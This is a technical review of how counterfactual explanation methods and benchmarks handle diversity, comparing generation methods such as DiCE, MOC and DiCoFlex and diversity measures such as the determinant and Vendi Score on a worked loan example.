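CEL's documentation is inconsistent about diversity. Furman and colleagues advertise diversity metrics on its front page, but none of the 18 metrics they list on the package's download page measures diversity.

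In Stefanowski's view, the missing diversity scores are part of a general neglect of evaluation, with no clear guidelines for choosing measures for counterfactuals apart from checking that they are valid. Very similar explainers can recommend changes to quite different features, and experiments have found no explainer that is best overall. Stefanowski also cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5% of which explicitly focused on evaluating methods in depth.

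The lack of agreement on how to measure diversity is an obstacle, but it can't be the main one, because toolkits each measure plausibility in their own way despite the same problem. CEL's package also offers seven measures of distance without settling on one, so it could offer two or three measures of diversity too.

A toolkit's developers might reply that more measures aren't always better, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) partly supports this. It found that adding metrics did not improve predictions of human judgments and often made them worse. But this is a reason to choose measures by their usefulness to people, and it doesn't seem to justify including seven distance measures and no diversity measure.

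### Benchmarks and method papers

Stefanowski points out that researchers design explainers to satisfy particular measures, then show that theirs beat earlier ones on the measures they selected. Microsoft's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML* fits this pattern, as it describes a framework for both "generating and evaluating" diverse sets.

Benchmark designers borrow from these papers. Pawelczyk and colleagues justify their cost measures by citing a consensus in the literature, and one of the papers they cite for it introduced DiCE. They adopted that paper's approach to distance but not to diversity. They also offered their benchmark, CARLA, to other researchers as a standard way to test new explainers. Researchers who use it get credit for proximity but not for diversity, which gives designers of new explainers less reason to pursue diversity.

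This feedback loop is an inference, but we can partly test it against toolkit developers' plans. If they saw diversity as a gap to fill, they would probably mention it as future work. In 2021, Pawelczyk and colleagues planned to add causal methods, more explainers and more datasets, and to make the explainers work with more software frameworks. In 2026, Furman and colleagues listed fairness, robustness, user-centred trade-offs and more complex kinds of data. Neither list includes diversity, although work on user-centred trade-offs could come to include it.

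Furman and colleagues recognise that one input can have several valid counterfactuals with different strengths. They conclude that a benchmark needs several measures, not that it should score several counterfactuals together. Their reasoning is consistent with the loop, but two short lists of plans are weak evidence for it. The loop also can't be very strong, since researchers kept publishing methods that produce sets of counterfactuals even though doing so earned no credit on the main benchmarks.

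### Are there too few methods to compare?

A simpler explanation is that few explainers return sets. Laugel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were still "few works in this direction". Yet their table marks 23 of 33 methods as having an explicit mechanism for diversity, and their text treats two more as explicit.

Not all of these methods suit a general benchmark. Several work only with linear models or decision trees, and methods without an explicit mechanism for diversity may return nearly identical counterfactuals. But even a third of them would be enough for a useful comparison.

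The shared toolkits CARLA and CEL together cover only four of the 33 methods in the table by Laugel and colleagues. CARLA's original benchmark included AR, a variant of AR for non-linear models, and DiCE. CARLA's later documentation lists 13 explainers, three of which are in the table: AR, DiCE and CRUDS, which divides the space of possible inputs into regions. CEL has 14 explainers, two of which are in the table: DiCE and CADEX.

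A toolkit can also include an explainer that produces sets of counterfactuals but run it to produce only one. DiCE is in both toolkits, but CARLA's benchmark used it to generate one counterfactual per person, and CEL's code does the same by default. The shortage of such methods is therefore mainly in what toolkits implement and run, much less in what researchers have invented.

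## How do methods produce several different counterfactuals?

The loan example can illustrate the three kinds of diversity that Laugel and colleagues distinguish: in criteria, in feature values and in actions.

A set is diverse in criteria if its members balance the criteria differently. For example, raising only income is sparser, while improving all three features a little is closer in straight-line distance, so a set with both lets the applicant choose between one large change and several small ones. A set is diverse in feature values if its members lie far apart, so raising income by 0.30 and raising it by 0.60 would count, even though both change the same feature. A set is diverse in actions if its members change different features, as set B's do, or move the same feature in opposite directions.

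Laugel and colleagues argue that a varied set of counterfactuals can serve unknown needs only if people can observe how the options differ. A loan applicant can see whether an option changes one feature or three, but can't tell from two counterfactuals alone which lies in a denser region of the data. To let the applicant weigh proximity against density, a lender could add context, for instance by marking one option as typical of approved applicants. Differences in the actions required are visible without added context. Laugel and colleagues support their view by argument and leave a user study to future work, but it gives a useful test for the methods below.

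### Rewarding variety in the objective

DiCE searches for all k counterfactuals at once. Mothilal and colleagues minimise this loss:

C(x) = argmin over c₁, …, cₖ of  (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · div(c₁, …, cₖ)

Here yloss penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision y, dist is the distance from the original input, and div is the determinant measure. div is near 0 for a set of near-copies and approaches 1 as the members move apart. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity matter, respectively. Mothilal and colleagues tried a grid of values and settled on λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. They used these values for every input because they thought it problematic to give people explanations made with different settings.

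The weights decide which of the example sets is best. Set B has an average cost of 0.30 and a determinant of about 0.32, while set C has an average cost of 0.67 and a determinant of 0.60. With the published weights, and leaving yloss aside, the loss is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.17 for B and 0.5 × 0.67 − 0.60 = −0.27 for C. Lower is better, so C ranks first despite its higher cost. Including yloss wouldn't change this, because C's members clear the threshold by more. If λ₁ rises to 0.8, B has a slightly lower loss than C. DiCE averages changes over features, while this example adds them up, but C also ranks first at the published weights if we average.

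DiCE searches by gradient descent, starting from k random points and adjusting them all together so that each step can push near-copies apart. This requires a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network. Categories have no gradients, so DiCE gives each one a number between 0 and 1, penalises any feature whose numbers don't add up to 1, and picks the category with the largest number at the end. An optional clean-up then returns continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the model's decision for the counterfactual stays the same. This makes each counterfactual sparser but doesn't account for the rest of the set, and Mothilal and colleagues found that the counterfactuals then differed from each other in fewer features.

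DiCE does not guarantee a minimum amount of diversity, because a set can make up for low diversity by doing better on the other terms in the objective. It tends to do well on the determinant measure, which it optimizes. Mothilal and colleagues were aware of this and evaluated DiCE by the average distance between pairs instead. This removes only part of the advantage, since moving the members apart generally raises both scores.

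Recent methods still use joint objectives of this kind. *GradCFA* (2026) keeps a determinant term much like DiCE's. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) adds terms for sparsity and plausibility, which also compete with diversity, and gives all the terms equal weight by default.

### Forbidding earlier answers

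Russell's method produces varied counterfactuals without measuring their diversity. It works on linear models and finds one counterfactual at a time with an integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver finds the nearest counterfactual exactly.

The programme uses whole-number variables to handle features that mix numbers with special codes. In one credit dataset, "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a code, such as −8 for "No Usable/Valid Trades or Inquiries". Russell gives each code its own on/off variable. A naive search could switch on several codes at once and describe a person who can't exist, so the programme requires each feature to be in exactly one state.

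Wachter and colleagues suggested that a search might find different counterfactuals by getting stuck in different local optima. Russell points out that with a linear model their objective has only one minimum, so a search cannot find different answers this way. Russell's method therefore solves the programme, forbids the changes it has just proposed, and solves again. If the last counterfactual moved a feature to a particular code, that code is forbidden but the feature's other codes remain available. If it changed a number, the number must stay at its original value, although the feature may still switch to a code. The method adds these constraints one by one and drops any that would leave no solution. It stops when it gets the same counterfactual twice in a row.

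In the loan example, suppose the solver breaks the initial tie by raising income by 0.30. With income frozen, it might then cut debt by 0.30, and with debt frozen too, it has to raise savings by 0.30. Freezing savings as well would leave no solution, so the method drops that restriction, gets the savings answer again and stops. The three counterfactuals it returns are exactly set B. If the solver had instead broken the initial tie by improving all three features by 0.10 each, the method would have frozen income and debt together, returned the savings option, and stopped with two counterfactuals.

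Russell's method guarantees variety in actions while unused changes remain, and then it can produce no more counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues never got more than four from it for anyone in their reoffending data, which has only five features. Each new counterfactual is also at least as far from the original input as the previous one, because the prohibitions can only reduce the options. The method should do well on measures that count how many features differ between counterfactuals, but there is no reason to expect it to do well on the distance between them, since each is the one nearest to the original input that is still allowed.

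*DCFO* (2025) applies the same idea to regions instead of changes. It explains why a data point counts as an outlier, and its search divides the space of possible inputs into regions. After finding the best counterfactual, it runs a new search in each region it has visited and accepts at most one counterfactual per region. The counterfactuals are therefore always in different regions, though two of them could still be close together on either side of a border.

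### Keeping every good trade-off

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) object to weighted objectives like DiCE's because the weights are hard to set in advance. Their method, MOC, treats validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as separate objectives, without weights, and looks for counterfactuals that no other candidate dominates.

MOC uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which starts with a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and mutates them to make new ones. Candidates that no other candidate dominates survive first, followed by those that only the first group dominates, and so on. When there isn't room for a whole group, the algorithm keeps the candidates with the fewest close neighbours. The original NSGA-II measures closeness by scores on the objectives. Dandl and colleagues explain that MOC also measures it by feature values, to favour candidates that have unusual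 feature values. The search ends after a set number of generations, or when the hypervolume stops improving for long enough.

The user gets the whole collection and can weigh the criteria afterwards. The counterfactuals vary in how well they meet each criterion, and the preference for isolated candidates adds some variety in feature values. But that preference only decides between candidates of equal rank, which helps explain why all 22 valid counterfactuals for the bank customer reduced the loan amount. The customer's collection also included 31 invalid counterfactuals because validity is only one of the objectives, so a candidate that narrowly misses the desired decision can be kept if it is very close to the original.

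MOC tends to score well on hypervolume because it uses that measure to decide when to stop. But it is a genetic algorithm, so it can only approximate the full set of undominated counterfactuals. MAPOCAM guarantees that its counterfactuals are undominated. *P²CE* (2026) reports that MAPOCAM took 100 seconds on a Taiwanese dataset with a neural network, while P²CE took less than one second.

### Starting from different places

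The simplest way to get several counterfactuals is to run the search from several random starting points, which can lead to different local optima if the model isn't linear. *δ-CLUE* (2021) does this for a slightly different problem, finding changes to an input that would make the model confident in its prediction. For example, it might change an ambiguous handwritten digit into a clear 7 or a clear 9.

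*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) describes δ-CLUE, a method for finding several counterfactuals for one input. A generative model compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and the search changes those numbers instead of the pixels, which keeps the results realistic. δ-CLUE picks random starting points around the compressed original and runs gradient descent from each to reduce the model's uncertainty. After every step, it moves the candidate back if it is further than a distance δ from the compressed original. A larger δ gives the search more optima to find, but the counterfactuals can lie further from the original.

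Random restarts don't optimise any diversity measure or guarantee any variety. Ley and colleagues found that many of the resulting counterfactuals were redundant, and that it could take a large number of runs to find the different reachable optima.

Their successor, ∇-CLUE, subtracts a diversity term from the average loss, much as DiCE does:

L(z₁, …, zₖ) = (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) − λ_D · D(z₁, …, zₖ)

Each z is a compressed counterfactual, D is any of several diversity measures, and λ_D is its weight. With λ_D = 0, this is δ-CLUE again. The random starting points are still necessary, because if all k candidates began at the same point, they would all be updated in the same way and remain identical, whatever the diversity weight.

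Ley and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and credit data, generating ten counterfactuals per input and using the determinant as D. As they raised λ_D, diversity also rose on almost every other measure they tried, which is encouraging because optimising one measure could have improved only that measure. The model's average uncertainty rose only slightly. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity. But they tested only the eight most uncertain inputs in each dataset and didn't check how much the results depend on the random starting points.

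### Choosing a varied subset from a pool

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, want sets of counterfactuals for a different reason: to give nearly identical applicants similar explanations. An explainer that gives only the nearest counterfactual can't always do this.

Suppose the model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone outside it. An applicant 0.01 to the right of the centre has their nearest counterfactual on the right edge, and an applicant 0.01 to the left has theirs on the left edge. The applicants are 0.02 apart, but their counterfactuals are 2 apart, a hundred times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the applicants move closer to the centre. A better search algorithm wouldn't help, because both counterfactuals are already the nearest ones.

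Returning more counterfactuals does help. Imagine an explainer that returns every counterfactual whose distance is within ε of the minimum. Let c be the nearest counterfactual for applicant x₁, and let x₂ be a second refused applicant less than ε/2 away. Write m₁ and m₂ for the distances from each applicant to their own nearest counterfactual. Going via x₁ gives

d(x₂, c) ≤ d(x₂, x₁) + m₁

and the same reasoning gives m₁ ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + m₂. Together,

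d(x₂, c) ≤ m₂ + 2·d(x₁, x₂) < m₂ + ε

so c is in the second applicant's set too. This protects the nearest counterfactual, and gives weaker protection to others the closer they are to being nearest. Those right at the limit can drop out after a tiny change. The trouble is that the full set is usually infinite, and most of it consists of near-copies.

Leofante and Potyka approximate it in four steps:

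1. Take the training examples that already get the desired decision and sort them by distance from the applicant.
2. Keep the closest ones, either a fixed number or all those within a tolerance.
3. Go through them from nearest to furthest, and accept each one only if it differs enough from every example accepted so far. "Differs enough" can mean a minimum distance, or a minimum angle as seen from the applicant.
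4. For each accepted example, repeatedly halve the line between it and the applicant to find the closest point that still gets the desired decision.

The angle test keeps only A1 from set A, because all three members lie in the same direction from the applicant. Set C passes because its members lie at right angles to each other. Step 4 then moves each of them straight back toward the applicant until it reaches the threshold. The income rise of 0.60, the debt cut of 0.60 and the savings rise of 0.80 all shrink to 0.30, which turns set C into set B.

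Step 4 doesn't change directions, so the final set still satisfies the minimum angle. This nearly guarantees variety in actions, since a different direction means a different mix of changes. The final set may violate the minimum distance, however, because step 4 can bring the counterfactuals closer together. Consistent with this, skipping step 4 on a diabetes dataset raised the average distance between counterfactuals from 1.39 to 1.71, but also raised their average distance from the input from 1.13 to 1.38.

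Leofante and Potyka tested robustness by generating up to five counterfactuals for an input, changing the input slightly at random, generating a new set and measuring the distance between the two sets. They compared their method with DiCE on five datasets and reported results for three of them in the main paper. On all three, their method's sets changed less than DiCE's. The average distance between old and new sets was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE on diabetes data, and 0.88 and 1.73 on data about the popularity of news articles. Their method took a fraction of a second per input, while DiCE took more than a minute.

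Some of that gap has little to do with diversity. Their diabetes counterfactuals were about 38% closer to the input than DiCE's, so everything about them, including any movement, is on a smaller scale. On the news data, they were 25% closer but moved about half as much, so scale doesn't fully explain the gap. DiCE also starts from random points, while their four steps involve no chance, so DiCE might give a different set even if the input hadn't changed. Rerunning it on the same input would show how much this matters. The method should reliably do well on proximity and stability, but it optimises neither the determinant nor the average distance between members.

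### Sampling from a learned distribution

All the methods described so far run a new search for every person. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a generative model once and then draws as many counterfactuals from it as needed. The model is a conditional normalizing flow, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. It is conditional because it takes the person's data and the desired decision as inputs.

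Training such a model would normally require examples of good counterfactuals, which nobody has. DiCoFlex uses real people as substitutes. For each person in the training data, it finds the K most similar people who got the desired decision and trains the flow to make those people likely outputs. The substitutes are valid because they got the desired decision, realistic because they are real people, and close because they are neighbours.

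What counts as a neighbour is adjustable. The distance is

dₚ(x, x′) = (Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. With p = 0.01, any change to a feature adds almost the same amount to the distance, however large the change is, so the nearest neighbours are those that differ in the fewest features. DiCoFlex trains with different values of p, and users can pick one when they ask for counterfactuals. They can also list features that shouldn't change, which makes changes to those features much less likely but doesn't rule them out. On census data, listing age cut the rate at which it changed from 83% to 7%.

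DiCoFlex has no diversity term and doesn't guarantee variety. Its samples differ to the extent that the neighbours differ. If most of the approved people near our applicant simply earn more, most of the samples will raise the applicant's income. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) samples in proportion to quality, which it presents as a guarantee of diversity. This makes two equally good counterfactuals equally likely to be drawn, but two draws can still be close together, and if most of the good counterfactuals are in one area, most of the draws will be too.

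Furman and colleagues use hypervolume as their diversity score. This suits DiCoFlex, because learning from close, realistic neighbours improves the kinds of criteria that hypervolume rewards. The paper doesn't report how far apart the members of a set are, so it is unclear whether DiCoFlex would do well on spread. Once trained, DiCoFlex took about 0.12 seconds to generate one counterfactual for each of 100 people, while DiCE took over 1,000 seconds.

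### Imposing hard rules

A large reward for diversity can produce counterfactuals that describe impossible cases. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) use a tool from database research to prevent this. A denial constraint specifies a combination that must not occur, such as a person under 17 with a doctorate. Some constraints compare the counterfactual with existing records. In their housing example, one home can't have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type but less floor space.

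The method runs DiCE to get k counterfactuals, then uses a constraint solver to move each one to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. If the move undoes the change in the model's decision, the method runs DiCE again from the new point. Once it has at least k valid results, it picks k of them one at a time, using a score that increases with the determinant measure and decreases with distance from the original.

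Their example is a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, which the model values at under $1 million. DiCE suggests enlarging it to 1,750 square feet. This suggestion breaks the rule because the data include a smaller condo, at 1,400 square feet, with two bedrooms and two bathrooms. The solver shrinks the suggestion to 704 square feet, which brings the model's valuation back below $1 million, and another round produces a condo with three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. A large one-bedroom condo is unusual but possible, so "realistic" here means consistent with the patterns in a particular dataset. Bobek and colleagues instead treat similar rules as penalties, so an otherwise good counterfactual need not follow them strictly.

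The solver can reduce diversity by moving several different suggestions to almost the same permitted point. Asael and colleagues therefore require each new result to differ from every earlier one by more than one MAD in at least γ of the features that can change, and they used γ = 2. On the housing data, where the permitted space is tight, this rule raised the average determinant from 0.714 to 0.913, compared with 0.979 for unrestricted DiCE. The gains on the other three datasets were smaller, and all the figures come from only ten cases per dataset. The method should score well on the determinant, because both DiCE and the final selection optimise it.

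The separation rule must always be met, whereas DiCE can accept less diversity in return for a lower cost. If the MAD of each feature in the loan example is 0.10, the rule rejects set A, whose members differ only in income, and accepts set B, in which any two members differ by 0.30 in two features. However, the rule guarantees different feature values, not different actions. It would also accept a set in which one option raises income and cuts debt by 0.20 each and the other does the same by 0.40 each, even though an applicant who can't change one of those features could use neither option.

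## How can the spread within a set be measured?

Measures of spread combine the distances between the members of a set into one number. A set of k counterfactuals contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so sets A, B and C from the loan example have three distances each. As before, the distance between two counterfactuals is the sum of the absolute differences in their features.

In set A, the three incomes are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 apart. In set B, every pair is 0.60 apart, because going from one option to another means undoing one change of 0.30 and making a different one. In set C, the distances are 1.20, 1.40 and 1.40.

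A fourth set, D, helps to test how the measures treat duplicates. It contains B1 twice and B2 once, so it offers only two different actions, a rise in income and a cut in debt. Its distances are 0, 0.60 and 0.60. For an applicant, D is worse than B, which offers three actions, but better than A, which offers one.

### Averages, minimums and counts

The average pairwise distance is

average = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

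where cᵢ and cⱼ are members of the set and the sum counts each pair once. It is the distance to expect between two members picked at random. It is 0 if all the members are identical, and it has no fixed upper limit. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, call it arguably the most widely used way to quantify diversity, and cite examples from recommender systems, image generation and molecule design. It is 0.027 for set A, 0.60 for B, 1.33 for C and 0.40 for D.

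The minimum pairwise distance keeps only the closest pair:

minimum = minᵢ<ⱼ d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

It also runs from 0 upwards with no fixed limit, but it shows only whether any two members are near-copies. Its values are 0.02 for A, 0.60 for B, 1.20 for C and 0 for D.

Another option is to count the pairs that are further apart than a threshold t:

count = number of pairs with d(cᵢ, cⱼ) > t

This count ranges from 0 to k(k − 1)/2. It is included in the DFKI catalogue, the online companion to *Unifying VXAI*, a review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025). With t = 0.50, the count is 0 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. With t = 1.00, B falls to 0 while C stays at 3, and with t = 0.01, A reaches the maximum. The result therefore depends mostly on the threshold, and the data provide no basis for choosing the right one.

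Mironov and Prokhorenkova discuss a related count from chemistry, the size of the largest group of members that are all more than t apart. With t = 0.50, it is 1 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, which happen to match the number of different actions in each set. It has the same problem with thresholds. If t is too high, every set scores 1, and if t is too low, the score is just the number of distinct members. The unique fraction in Recourse Bench is close to this count with t = 0.

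Mothilal and colleagues also measure the share of features on which two members differ, averaged over all pairs:

share = 2/(k(k − 1)m) · Σᵢ<ⱼ (number of features on which cᵢ and cⱼ differ)

This is the average pairwise distance again, with distance measured as the number of features that differ divided by m, the total number of features. It ranges from 0 to 1. Set A scores 0.33 because each pair differs only in income. B and C both score 0.67 because each pair differs in two of the three features, and D scores 0.44.

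The share ignores the size of a difference, so it is the only one of these measures that never gives C a higher score for its larger changes. For the same reason, it scores A too high. Incomes of 0.70 and 0.72 count as different, so A gets half of B's score even though its average distance is less than a twentieth of B's. The maximum share also depends on k. If a feature has only two possible values, at most two of the three pairs can differ on it when there are three counterfactuals, and at most 25 of the 45 pairs when there are ten.

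The share and the average can rank sets differently on real data. Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on reoffending data whose only continuous feature was the number of prior offences. DiCE's sets had a larger average distance on that feature than sets made without its diversity term. But when they requested up to six counterfactuals, the sets made without the diversity term had a slightly higher share of pairs that differed on that feature.

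### The determinant and the Vendi Score

The determinant measure, which DiCE rewards during its search, first turns distances into similarities:

Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Identical members have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. K is the k × k table of these similarities, and the measure is its determinant, det(K). With three members, whose similarities are a, b and c, this is

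det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

In set B, every distance is 0.60, so every similarity is 1/1.60 = 0.625. The determinant is 1 + 2(0.625)³ − 3(0.625)² = 0.316. Set A scores 0.0015 and C scores 0.604. D scores 0, as does any set with an exact duplicate.

If we represent each member as an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space, with similar members pointing in similar directions, the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. It ranges from 0, when arrows point the same way, to 1, when they are all at right angles. A score of 0.316 has no everyday interpretation beyond this squared volume.

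Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret. They developed it outside counterfactual research and tried it on molecules, images and text. The idea is from ecology, where an "effective number" of species describes how varied a population is. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species accounts for nearly all the trees, the effective number is close to one.

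To compute the Vendi Score, we divide every entry of K by k and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ of the result. These are k numbers that add up to 1 and play the part of the species' shares of the population. If all the members are alike, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0. If they have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/k. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1 for identical members to k for members with no similarity. Set B has eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which give a score of 2.09. By this measure, B is about as varied as a set of two completely dissimilar options. A scores 1.10, C scores 2.53 and D scores 1.56.

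The determinant is the product of the same eigenvalues (before the division by k). An exact duplicate makes one eigenvalue zero, so the determinant is also zero, whereas a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the Vendi Score.

| Measure | Possible range | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0 upwards | 0.027 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Minimum pairwise distance | 0 upwards | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
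| Pairs more than 0.50 apart | 0 to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of features that differ | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Determinant | 0 to 1 | 0.0015 | 0.316 | 0.604 | 0 |
| Vendi Score | 1 to 3 | 1.10 | 2.09 | 2.53 | 1.56 |

All six measures rank B above A, so any of them would detect the problem that the single-counterfactual benchmarks miss. But the average, the minimum, the determinant and the Vendi Score all rank C above B, although C consists of the same three actions as B at more than twice the cost.

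### Duplicates

The minimum and the determinant rank D below A, although D offers two actions and A only one, because a single repeated counterfactual reduces both measures to zero, whatever else is in the set. Friedman and Dieng criticize the determinant for this. Mothilal and colleagues add small random amounts to the diagonal of K to keep the calculation stable, so software may report a tiny number instead of zero.

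Removing exact duplicates before scoring would help set D, but it would not help a set with two income options that differ by only 0.001. That set's minimum distance would be 0.001, and its determinant would also be close to zero.

The average has the opposite weakness, because it can be higher for a set with duplicates than for a set of distinct options. If four counterfactuals differ in one feature, with values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, four of the six pairs are 0.60 apart and the other two are duplicates, so the average distance is 0.40. With values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is only 0.33. The pair count can have the same weakness. For example, with a threshold of 0.30, it is four for the set with duplicates and three for the set without.

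The minimum is correctly lower for the duplicates (0) than for the distinct values (0.20), as are the determinant (0 and 0.03) and the Vendi Score (1.62 and 1.90).

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that this also happens in larger sets. They placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The largest possible average distance, 0.91, comes from stacking four points in each corner, while a more even arrangement scores 0.71. An explainer that maximised only the average distance would therefore push its counterfactuals to the extremes and leave the middle empty. A penalty for distance from the original input limits this, since the extremes are usually far from that input.

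Average distance can also miss variety in how features combine. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with objects that vary in shape and colour, where objects that share only their shape or only their colour are half as similar as identical ones. Suppose one set has two red circles and two blue squares, and another has one of each combination of the two shapes and colours. The average dissimilarity is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

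*Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, a 2023 paper, introduces versions of the Vendi Score that differ in their sensitivity to rare items, and recommends the "infinite order" version for detecting duplicates. That advice may not suit a handful of counterfactuals. The infinite-order score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and it falls by only 11% from set B to set D, compared with 25% for the standard score.

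### Sets of different sizes

The determinant falls as an explainer adds equally distinct options. Suppose the loan model also used the number of years in the current job, and an applicant could succeed by raising that feature alone by 0.30. This fourth option would be 0.60 away from each member of B. The determinant is 0.61 for two members that are 0.60 apart, 0.32 for three and 0.15 for four. The average distance stays at 0.60, while the Vendi Score rises from 1.62 to 2.09 and then 2.47.

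With similarities computed this way, adding a member can never raise the determinant, so a single counterfactual would get the best possible score, 1. Ley and colleagues avoid this by setting the diversity of a single counterfactual to 0 where a measure needs it.

The average distance can also fall when an option is added. Improving income, debt and savings by 0.10 each is a valid option with a total change of 0.30, the same as each member of B. It is only 0.40 away from each of them, so adding it to B lowers the average distance from 0.60 to 0.50. The determinant drops from 0.32 to 0.10. The applicant still has every option in B and now has another, but of these three measures only the Vendi Score rises, from 2.09 to 2.28.

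The average and the determinant therefore allow fair comparisons only between sets of the same size. Even if every explainer is asked for k counterfactuals, set sizes can still differ if the evaluator discards invalid ones, because explainers that produce more invalid counterfactuals end up with smaller sets.

### Scores that bunch near the top

As distance grows, similarity falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the determinant barely changes once the members are far apart. If five counterfactuals are all 20 apart, the determinant is 0.979. Doubling every distance to 40 raises it only to 0.994.

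An example by Asael and colleagues with two pairs of homes shows how early this begins. The first pair is two condos in Queens that differ by one bedroom and 100 square feet. The second is a small Manhattan condo and a three-bedroom house in Brooklyn. The distance between the homes is about 1.2 in the first pair and 6.9 in the second, but the determinants are 0.786 and 0.983.

Their experiments are useful for comparing measures because they report three measures for the same sets of five counterfactuals. The experiments compare DiCE with their own method for realistic counterfactuals, run with and without its separation rule.

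| Dataset | Method | Determinant | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | DiCE | 0.976 | 21.71 | 12.33 |
| | Realistic, with separation rule | 0.959 | 16.13 | 9.00 |
| | Realistic, without it | 0.945 | 15.95 | 8.03 |
| New York housing | DiCE | 0.979 | 38.64 | 10.76 |
| | Realistic, with separation rule | 0.913 | 21.40 | 5.05 |
| | Realistic, without it | 0.714 | 21.34 | 3.23 |
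| Tax | DiCE | 0.886 | 8.23 | 5.00 |
| | Realistic, with separation rule | 0.881 | 7.99 | 4.91 |
| | Realistic, without it | 0.870 | 7.99 | 4.18 |
| Census | DiCE | 0.989 | 28.76 | 20.97 |
| | Realistic, with separation rule | 0.989 | 29.45 | 20.60 |
| | Realistic, without it | 0.901 | 31.88 | 20.33 |

Asael and colleagues conclude that realism reduces diversity by only about 3% on most datasets, which is true when diversity is measured by the determinant. On the Adult data, the determinant of their full method is 1.7% below DiCE's, but its average distance is 26% lower and its minimum distance 27% lower. On the housing data, the determinant drops by 7% and the average distance by 45%. The loss of average distance isn't necessarily bad, since some of DiCE's distance on the housing data came from unrealistic suggestions that overshot. But a reader who saw only the determinants would think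 the two methods' sets were much more similar in spread than they are.

The determinant also falls when some counterfactuals are close together, even if the average distance stays about the same. On the housing data, the separation rule barely changed the average distance (21.40 with it, 21.34 without it) but raised the determinant by 28% and the minimum distance by 56%. Without the rule, some counterfactuals were close together, while others were far enough away to keep the average up.

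On the census data, the version without the separation rule has the highest average distance but the lowest determinant. Its determinants also vary far more, with a standard deviation of 0.285, compared with 0.002 for the other two methods. If about one set in eleven contained a duplicate and scored 0, while the rest scored 0.989, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match the reported values. The paper doesn't give results for individual sets, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than a general loss of spread. An evaluator could check it by reporting, alongside the mean, how many sets contain near-copies.

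A high determinant is also weak evidence that an explainer did anything to produce variety. On credit-approval data, GradCFA scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for DiCE, 0.68 for CARE and 0.35 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. A version of GradCFA that optimized only for validity and proximity scored 0.86, slightly more than DiCE, and adding the diversity term raised that only to 0.92. On a dataset about obesity, the same addition raised the determinant from 0.04 to 0.84, so the measure can be informative when scores aren't already near the top without that term.

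### How scaling changes the scores

The scale of the distances affects how soon the scores bunch together. GradCFA and Asael and colleagues add up the differences across features, while Mothilal and colleagues average them. Some researchers rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, and others divide it by its MAD. For the loan sets, the choice changes the scores as follows, assuming every feature has a MAD of 0.10.

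| How distance is computed | Determinant: A | B | C | Vendi Score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences averaged over features | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| Differences added up | 0.0015 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 2.09 | 2.53 |
| Differences divided by MAD, then added up | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.62 | 2.94 | 2.99 |

Changing the scale never changes the order of the sets here, but it moves B's determinant from 0.07 to 0.94 for the same counterfactuals. C scores three times as high as B on the first scale and nearly the same on the last. Determinants from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers compute distance in the same way. The Vendi Score has a more natural unit, but it also depends on the scale, with B containing about one and a half effective options on one scale and nearly three on another.

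Average distance is more predictable, because multiplying every distance by ten multiplies the average by ten. The ratio between two sets' averages stays the same if all the features are rescaled equally. Otherwise, the features with the smallest MADs count the most.

Averaging over features also makes explanations appear less varied when a dataset has many columns that the counterfactuals leave unchanged. If the loan data had a fourth feature that no counterfactual changed, the averaged distance between members of B would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, and the share of features that differ would fall from 0.67 to 0.50.

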